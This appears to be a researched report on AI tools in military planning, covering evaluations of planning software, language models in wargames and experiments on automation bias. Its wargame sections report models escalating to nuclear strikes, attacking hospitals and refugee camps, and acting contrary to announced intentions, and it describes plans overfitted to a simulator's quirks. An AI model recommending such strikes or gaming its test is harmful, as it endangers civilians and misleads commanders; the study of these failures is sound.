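The September sprint came closest to real planning. Operators and software had to plan airstrikes, move aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electronic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent for plans made by people.

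The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the results for the others. Choosing the best tool after the test means that its score tends to overstate how well it performs. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each producing viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and each writes 30 plans. The best of the seven will score about 93 per cent on average, by luck alone.

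Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that people at the company had standardised all the tool's data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative documents before the test. A headquarters in a real crisis would have to do the same work with late and conflicting reports. If an officer needed an hour for this, that hour would add to the minute the tool takes to produce a plan.

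The organisers deliberately took the human participants outside their usual training, gave them an hour and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but not the other domains, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They each received about 20 pages of briefing, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and forgot or misremembered some of it. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for the data they normally work with. Experienced planners on a familiar problem would probably do much better than 48 per cent.

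Viability is also a low standard. In this test, according to Richards and Arrington in *The Machine Staff* (2026), it essentially meant staying within limits such as fuel and the forces available, so a plan to send the whole brigade up the main road could count as viable even if it would lose a third of the brigade. Measuring quality would require experienced officers to rank human and machine plans without knowing which were which, and the organisers to play the plans out against a capable enemy. One American participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators a starting point.

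The public accounts of the September test omit the number of operators and plans, the rules for judging viability, who did the judging, and whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. They also give no figure for plans that people made with the software's help, although the sprint was meant to test people and machines working together.

The missing sample sizes matter less because the gap is so wide. If 12 of 25 human plans were viable, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 67 per cent, still far below 97 per cent. The sprint is good evidence that software with clean data can apply many written limits faster and more consistently than tired people working on an unfamiliar problem, but it does not establish that machines plan better than a trained staff.

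Weather was again a weak point. The simulation could not fully represent it, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Thunderforge and Agent Network

The Pentagon is also developing planning software for its large regional headquarters. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead work on a prototype called Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that Scale AI would work with Anduril and Microsoft, starting at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Scale AI promised AI agents that would always work under human oversight.

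The time saving usually quoted for Thunderforge, 36 per cent, comes from its vendor, Scale AI. The company's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, applies the figure to strategic and operational planning as a whole. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an item about the same e-book, makes the narrower claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization", which it does not name. If mission analysis takes a third of the planning time, for example, cutting it by 36 per cent saves only 12 per cent of the total.

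*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI and Data Machines, is a much more detailed test of mission analysis. The researchers gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. Planning experts wrote 1,257 requirements for a sound analysis, covering points to include and mistakes to avoid. Another language model graded the results, and its judgments agreed with those of four trained planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another.

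The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that had to be pieced together from several facts, and 33 per cent of those that had to be inferred. The models did worst on the information the commander would need before deciding. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference. A course of action built on a model's mission analysis may therefore start with large gaps, but the test cannot show whether the models do better or worse than officers, because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison.

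Agent Network, launched in June 2026, is meant to work faster and closer to combat. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department is developing it with Palantir (whose software underlies the Maven Smart System), a newer company called Lumbra, and the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The department states that the system does not select or strike targets on its own. It promises rigorous testing, but its announcement includes no results, so there is no public evidence yet on how good the options are.

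### Staff colleges and allied forces

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a small experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students did a mission analysis by hand, while two others built a set of AI agents to do the same task. The larger team took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents, for a total of about four person-hours.

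The AI brief scored 60 per cent for equivalence to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The article rates the AI's mission and problem statements as clearer than the students'. But the scale took the human brief as the standard, so the AI brief could not score higher for including something the students had missed. The comparison was also a single trial, and the article does not state who did the scoring.

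The AI brief left out the risk assessments because the students' instructions to the agents had not covered them properly. The agent that compiled the final brief received only the other agents' summaries, not the original order, so it could not detect the omission. Giving that agent the order as well would be a simple improvement.

In a separate trial at the same college, 32 students, including some from other countries, tested courses of action in an AI-enabled wargame. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped to build it, told the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that the most valuable lesson was not to accept the first answer. Marine Corps University built an experimental planning model called Hermes with Scale AI, and War on the Rocks reports that officers had to spend time teaching the programmers what planners do. After later exercises at the Marine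 Corps' staff college, War on the Rocks also published a warning that planning teams would make little use of such tools unless the teams changed how they worked.

Most of this work concerns large headquarters. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) describes a significant gap at lower levels, where units struggle to adopt automated systems at scale. In 2024 the US government invited small companies to propose ways to automate courses of action.

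There is much less public evidence from other countries. Canadian and British operators took part in the American sprints, but the published results are not broken down by nationality. NATO has a research group on military uses of language models. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025), presented at a NATO symposium, describes long conversations with Microsoft's Copilot at a Finnish university. Copilot summarised military documents well, but when the researchers repeated a conversation on another day, its suggestions had changed for no apparent reason. They concluded that any military use would need extensive testing. Neither the South Korean design nor the Chinese system has a published trial by a working staff.

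### How a reviewer finds the faults

Invented facts are the best-known failure of language models. A reviewer can catch them by tracing every unit, number and place in the plan to a source document. Invented facts may be rare when a tool works from a fixed set of documents. Ohlund's team saw none in September. In MA-Bench, less than 2 per cent of the missed requirements came from wrong or unsupported content.

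A more common mistake was to turn a doubtful report into a fact. In the part of the brief that lists what is known, the models made the mistakes that the experts had warned of in 44 per cent of the cases where those mistakes were possible. An intelligence summary might read "one unconfirmed report of tanks at the ford", and the plan might read "tanks hold the ford". A reviewer who checks only that the statement has a source will pass it, so reviewers also have to compare the wording with the source to see whether "unconfirmed" or "probably" has been dropped.

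Infeasible steps are easier to find, because a second program can check ranges, fuel and timings. It will miss any limit that nobody entered, such as the effect of cloud on an infrared sensor. A reviewer can test for this by changing one fact and running the tool again. If the sky changes from clear to overcast and the choice of weapon stays the same, the tool may not be using the weather. Vidra and colleagues found a similar fault in their own software, where changing how they framed a scenario made no difference to the plans because the program stored the setting but never used it. With a language model, the reviewer should also run the unchanged version several times, since Copilot's answers varied even when the facts stayed the same.

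A long list of options may contain only one or two distinct ideas. Ten plans for the bridge might include eight that cross at the same ford at different hours, and one night of heavy rain would rule out all eight. Vidra and colleagues measured how much their options differed. Of every eight possible enemy plans they drew, only about two on average were worth keeping, because for each of the others there was another plan at least as good on every measure. A reviewer can group the options by route, main force and timing, then ask which would still work without a particular bridge, tanker or radio link. If they all depend on the same thing, the staff need to ask for a plan that doesn't.

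Omissions are the hardest fault to see, and in MA-Bench they made up at least 60 per cent of the missed requirements. In one case, a document named seven partner governments, but the model's brief referred only to "willing regional partners". The phrase reads well, but a planner cannot use it to arrange landing rights. The Small Wars Journal article acknowledges that well-organised text can also hide priorities that a human staff would have argued over.

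Before opening a draft plan, a reviewer can list what it must settle, then look for each item. This reveals omissions more reliably than reading the draft more carefully. The reviewer can also ask what has to be true for each step to work. "The lead battalion crosses at the ford at 05:00 and holds the far bank by 07:00" is clear, but it assumes that the water is shallow enough for the battalion's vehicles. If no document gives the depth, the staff need to send an engineer to measure it before they compare the plan with others.

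## Testing plans against simulated opponents

Even if the ford is shallow enough, the brigade's plan can fail because of how the enemy responds. Staffs test for this in a wargame, played in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. One officer opens with the brigade's action, sending two battalions across the ford at 05:00. The officer playing the enemy reacts by moving the defenders' reserve tanks from the bridge to the ford. The staff then choose a counteraction, perhaps sending the third battalion to attack the bridge now that its defence is weaker. They estimate the losses, note any decision the commander will have to make, and start the next turn from the new positions.

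A staff with two hours may play each plan only once, against the enemy response they think most likely. Park and colleagues warn that a wrong forecast of this response can ruin a plan. Software can play the same plan many times against many responses and quickly summarise the results. At a Chinese state-owned defence company, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, ran a simulated battle ten times in each of five settings and had language models report on the results. Each report took about one to five minutes. People and other language models scored the reports, giving layout as much weight as completeness, but the scores do not measure whether the advice would work against a real enemy.

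If a plan wins seven of ten simulation runs, its true success rate in the simulation could plausibly be from 35 to 93 per cent. If it wins 700 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 67 and 73 per cent. More runs don't correct a mistake in the simulation itself, such as the wrong depth for a river, because every run repeats it.

### Combat simulations and language models

A physics-based combat simulation calculates how fast vehicles move over the ground, which sensors detect them and how likely each weapon is to hit. Its enemy usually follows a script or fixed rules. A language model can play the enemy more freely, choosing moves from a written description of the situation, but it does not calculate their physical results. The two can therefore check different things:

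| Question about the plan | Combat simulation | Language model playing the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Can two battalions cross by 07:00? | Yes, if its data on the river and vehicles are right | No, it may accept an impossible crossing |
| How many vehicles might the brigade lose? | An estimate for each enemy move in its program | A guess |
| What enemy moves have the staff overlooked? | Only those its designers included | It can suggest some |
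| What will the enemy actually do? | No | No |

Designers can combine a language model with a simulation, so that the model chooses the enemy's moves and the simulation works out what happens. Thunderforge, the Pentagon's planning prototype, is meant to include both. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) quotes official plans for it to provide "automated wargaming of courses of action". A combined system still shows only how a plan performs against the opponents in the software.

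### Beating the simulator instead of the enemy

Suppose a program tries thousands of versions of the bridge plan against a simulated enemy that always sends its reserve to the first place attacked. The version that wins most often makes a noisy feint at the bridge, then sends everything else across the ford. A more cautious plan holds one battalion back until the enemy has committed its reserve. Here are invented success rates for both:

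| Simulated enemy | Feint plan | Plan with a battalion in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Sends its reserve to the first place attacked | 95% | 80% |
| Waits until it has found the main attack | 40% | 70% |
| Keeps its reserve at the ford | 20% | 65% |

A program that plays only against the first enemy will choose the feint, which does badly against the other two. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the plan fits a quirk of the test rather than the problem the test represents. Another thousand runs against the same enemy would only make the estimate of 95 per cent more precise.

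Errors in the simulated physics can mislead a program in the same way. If simulated tanks never get stuck in mud, a program that tries enough routes will find a winning one across a marsh. Language models also tend to respond in certain ways, and a program that tries enough plans against one will find those tendencies.

### Language models in simulated crises

The best-known tests of language models as wargame players concern crises between states rather than battles. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios, and all five escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict. In that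 peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's actions, about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's, and 7 per cent of those chosen by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. These models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the design.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine.

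The researchers also described all the simulated players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and neither description significantly changed the models' choices. That is a serious fault in a wargame opponent, because a staff needs to test a plan against both cautious and reckless enemies. These models are obsolete, and newer ones may play such roles better. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found similar escalation in 12 later models, including GPT-4o and o1.

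Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

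No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the part of the scale that starts with a limited nuclear strike. This figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the steps above that strike are only threats. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the game's random accidents turned a lesser choice into a full attack.

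The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more drastic action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. According to the briefing for one scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action". The game's design therefore partly explains the high rate of nuclear moves.

Deadlines also made a large difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2's highest move was typically to deploy tactical nuclear weapons, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, its highest move was typically to threaten to destroy cities, and it won six out of eight. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

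In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened, so Gemini predicted that it would launch a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple nuclear strikes. A military staff can make the same mistake if it tailors its plan to an enemy's past behaviour.

### The benchmark of legal risk and moral harm

Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' game to study which targets language models would attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games, in which six invented countries fought an air war over 14 turns. At least one country attacked a civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in 17 per cent of Gemini's games, about a third of GPT-4o's and 67 per cent of Llama's. All three models also attacked sites with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations, averaging 15 to 17 such strikes per game.

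Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because these figures are based on so few attacks, they are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

The percentages look less extreme given how many decisions each game involved. Six countries, each taking three actions a turn, made up to 252 choices per game, and five of the 30 available actions were attacks on civilian targets. Choosing at random would produce about 42 such attacks per game, while Llama averaged 3.5 and Gemini 0.9. The models mostly avoided these targets, but deliberately attacking even one hospital would normally be a war crime.

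Half of the available actions were strikes of some kind, and Drinkall accepts that this may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human players for comparison. It is good evidence that models differ in how often they choose unlawful targets and that a single short test could miss the problem, but it does not show how often a planning tool would propose such targets to a staff.

### From crisis games to staff work

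A model playing a national leader has a different task from one helping a staff find weak points in a plan. The leader's role includes a rival, a reputation to protect and a way to win. A staff officer might ask the model only which of the brigade's timings depend on a bridge staying intact.

Two studies from August 2026 asked models for advice, which is closer to staff work, and included some newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios in thousands of variations. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

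The answers were often unstable. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The share of nuclear recommendations also varied with the country the model was advising, averaging 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

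Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each advised a country on the last move of a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Language made little difference to GPT-5.2, which recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs in every condition.

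GPT-5.2 almost always recommended nuclear use in Touchent's game but almost never did in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. A model's score in one game does not reliably predict how it would behave in a military headquarters. The August results also may not apply to the stronger models that companies have released since.

Users can also change the results deliberately. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its word choices less random cut it by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

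The results show that instructions matter, but they come from one model and ten runs of each version. The score measured only escalation, so a country could improve its score by giving up its aims. In a wargame, the same instruction could do harm by making the simulated enemy too timid.

People also escalate in games. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, an American weapon misfired between the two moves and killed Chinese militia members. Of the human teams that had tried to calm the crisis in the first move, 65 per cent became aggressive in the second. For the three models, the figure was between 73 and 86 per cent. A model's escalation is therefore a failing only if people in the same game would have shown more restraint, and most of these studies had no human players for comparison.

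The main reply to these objections is Rosen and Anderson-Samways' point that software can shape a choice before a person makes it. Suppose a staff asks a model for five ways to stop enemy supplies, and four involve bombing power stations or railways. The commander may choose the mildest option and believe it is cautious, although a different model would have suggested blocking a road. Rivera and colleagues also worry that busy leaders will follow such advice with little thought.

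This concern is reasonable, since the models in these studies clearly differed in what they recommended under identical conditions. But the studies measured the models' choices, and Jensen and colleagues leave the effect on a commander to future research. Their fixed lists of options also differ from real use. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all topics, the alternatives the models gave often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A blind comparison of open-ended options from several models and several experienced officers, judged on how violent, lawful and varied they are, would test the concern more directly.

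### Designing a sound test

The staff should test the bridge plan and at least one rival plan against several simulated enemies. One might follow its published doctrine, another might hold back its reserve, and a third might know the brigade's plan in advance. If a language model plays the enemies, the staff should first check that its moves change depending on whether they describe the enemy commander as cautious or reckless. They should also vary the physical assumptions, for example by slowing every vehicle by a fifth. They should give the worst result as much weight as the average, because the real enemy will try to bring it about.

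The number of runs needed depends on the difference in success rate that the staff want to detect. They need about 300 runs of each plan to distinguish an 80 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one. A simulation can finish these runs overnight, which would be impossible with human players.

Human opponents are more useful for finding moves that the software lacks. Experienced officers should play the enemy, with freedom to choose their own moves and a clear incentive to win. If they defeat a plan by releasing water from a dam upstream to flood the ford, the designers can add that move to the simulation and run every plan again. Otherwise the staff may only revise the plan to deal with the dam, without learning whether the other plans would have done better.

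The final test must use scenarios and opponents that the developer has not seen. Jensen and colleagues published their scenarios, which lets others repeat the work but also lets companies train models on them. An armed force should therefore keep some scenarios secret, write new ones after the developer has delivered the software, and stop using each one once the developer has seen the results. If a tool's plans win 90 per cent of the familiar games and 60 per cent of the new ones, the staff should assume the lower figure.

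## Measuring whether people rely on machine advice too much or too little

Even a tool whose plans work in new scenarios helps a headquarters only if the staff accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Researchers can measure this with an experiment in which a participant answers a question, receives advice that the researchers have deliberately made right or wrong, and then keeps or changes the answer. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can tell whether each change was an improvement.

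### Counting two kinds of error

Suppose an officer judges whether each of 100 aircraft is friendly or hostile, and the officer's first answer is right 60 times. The machine's advice is right for half the aircraft, whatever the officer answered first.

| First answer | Advice | Aircraft | Effect of changing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | Makes a mistake against the advice |
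| Wrong | Right | 20 | Corrects a mistake |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Makes a mistake by following the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Corrects a mistake against the advice |

Reliance on advice shows only in cases where the advice contradicts a person's first answer. In a test where two officers each start with 60 right answers, the advice might contradict 50 of each officer's answers, correctly 20 times and wrongly 30 times. An officer who accepts all 20 corrections and rejects all the wrong advice ends up with 80 right answers. An officer who rejects all 20 corrections and follows the wrong advice 20 times ends up with 40. Both changed 20 answers, so their overall switching rates are the same. Researchers therefore need separate rates for right and wrong advice. They need both because an officer who ignores every recommendation will have a perfect score on the wrong advice and the worst possible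 score on the right advice.

Judging whether someone relies too much on a tool requires knowing how accurate the tool is and how accurate the person is without it. If an officer is only guessing and the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, the best policy is to follow it every time, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Following wrong advice is therefore not always a sign of automation bias.

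### What knowing about AI does

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, report an experiment of this kind with 9,000 adults, surveyed in 2022 in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. Some features were partly or wholly hidden.

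Most of the time, participants then received advice from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were told that the source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They interpret it to mean that complete beginners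 distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a strong background rely on it about the right amount.

The curve alone does not establish the last step, because it combines changes made after right and wrong advice. People with a strong AI background may have changed their answers less often because they were better at spotting bad advice, or because they were more stubborn. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that led to the right answer rose with AI background from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent, which supports the first explanation. But this figure leaves out people who should have changed an answer and didn't.

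The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. The study is good evidence that reliance varies with AI background, but much weaker evidence that experts rely on machine advice the right amount.

Less skilled participants also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. This is sensible, since people who are bad at a task have more to gain from help.

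### Cadets and civilians

Future officers might resist bad advice better than the public because they train to make such decisions, or less well because they train to depend on their equipment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets, who did the same aircraft task in May 2025, with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. It counts errors only for the five easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

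| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, so the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of the roughly 258 trials where they could have done so (about 8 per cent), and the public in 143 of roughly 796 (about 18 per cent). Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI barely changes the figures. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

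The rates for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. If the advice was correct in about half the trials, the cadets' 229 rejections would cover nearly 90 per cent of those trials. The cadets could hardly have been wrong that often before seeing the advice, because they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. In most trials with correct advice, a cadet had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

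The 516 trials that Kahn and colleagues analysed seem to include some where the cadet and the algorithm agreed, although they say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets judging five easier aircraft each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. If trials with agreement were included, cadets who gave the right answer before receiving the same advice are counted as having rejected it.

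A rough correction for first answers that were already right changes the result considerably. The cadets switched in about 29 of roughly 258 trials with correct advice. If their first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, only about 59 of them needed correcting, so the cadets accepted about half the corrections. The same calculation for the public gives 78 switches for about 382 mistakes, or a fifth. These estimates are crude because the practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing, but the cadets may have been better at accepting needed corrections than the nearly equal rates in the table suggest.

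As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a cadet who keeps a wrong answer does not necessarily distrust the algorithm and may simply be confident in what they saw. The experiment offers some support for this, because cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from the AI as after advice from a human analyst. They switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the source as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the young public sample. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is a good habit, although in this experiment the advice was equally unreliable whether or not the source was described as extensively tested.

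Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, but accept that they cannot prove it. Skill could also explain it. The public sample's practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for the practice score, but five rounds measure skill poorly, because half of all people who guessed every time would get at least three right.

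The two groups also answered three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI probably changed little. This is less convincing for the cadets, since students tend to take up AI early. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male, whereas the cadets were American and 72 per cent male.

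The AI background score itself did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers accounted for the other differences. This counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, though a test for a straight-line relationship could miss a curve like the one in the larger survey. Repeating the experiment with American civilian students in the same year would remove several of these doubts.

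### Approving a strike

An officer who doubts the intelligence for an airstrike can withhold approval, whereas the aircraft task has no clearly cautious answer. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Participants read intelligence about a target from either the system or intelligence officers, then decided whether to approve a strike.

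Participants in the experiments were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay by one of the three researchers, reports no evidence of automation bias in the experiments. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writing often assumes, without testing it, that people will defer to a targeting system, but also warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

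The finding contradicts the idea that soldiers will automatically trust a machine more than a person. But a preference for intelligence from people does not show that participants accepted the right number of the machine's proposals. Suppose 40 out of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 70 when the intelligence comes from people and 60 when it comes from the machine. They are more cautious about the machine, yet they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes on its advice. Researchers would have to know which proposals were sound to judge whether participants were too cautious.

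The second experiment gave participants more information about the basis for each recommendation. A reader of the paper, commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this information as three points of source data. According to the paper's abstract, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation, while Shereshevsky writes that the extra detail eliminated the gap between the human and machine sources.

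Closing that gap is an improvement if the recommendations are sound, but a persuasive explanation could do harm if it leads people to accept wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A fuller test would attach explanations to both right and wrong recommendations. A useful explanation would lead people to accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.

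### When soldiers can see for themselves

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested advice that arrives while the user is looking at what it describes. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, each showing an unknown person carrying a gun, a camera or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but the rules allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

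Some clips had boxes and labels like those of an AI system that recognises objects. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision. What the person carried had a much larger effect. In the clearer version of one scene, trainees decided correctly an estimated 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle and 29 per cent when the person had a camera, based on the fitted model. Trainees therefore made many mistakes that correct labels could have helped them avoid, at least in the camera clips.

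The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the same scene, the results are compatible with correct labels making trainees from about nine percentage points worse than average to eight points better. The model also averages the effect of labels over all the objects, so a benefit confined to cameras might not show up. In the other scene, trainees were correct about 95 per cent of the time, which left little for labels to improve.

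Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. They also note that they had told the trainees the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. Their experiment suggests that adding software to a screen may change nothing. It is less informative about advice drawn from thousands of intelligence reports, because a commander cannot check that advice by looking.

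### Warnings that never appear

The aircraft experiments measured only errors of commission. Participants could not revise their answers when no advice arrived, so the researchers could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because a tool did not alert them. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick covered both types of error in the laboratory work that established the idea of automation bias in the 1990s.

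Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

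Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed an average of 0.18. Because both groups faced the same events, the difference came from having the aid rather than from general inattention.

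The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 89 correct responses over all 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, the averages were about 83 and 72. At these rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about 20 events, assuming students kept relying on it as much.

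Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the results should alarm cockpit designers. But the students had practised for only ten minutes, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of trained crews. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Trying to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so pilots who were already careful may simply have been more likely to feel accountable.

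Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed events the automated aid did not announce, and followed its wrong instructions, as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong instructions) but not errors of omission (missing events), probably because people have nothing to check when a warning is missing.

### Trust and behaviour

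Asking soldiers whether they trust AI is easier than observing how they use it. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of an AI-enabled military technology used in a large war. The survey randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, the number of civilian deaths and who regulated it. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects trust when several change at once.

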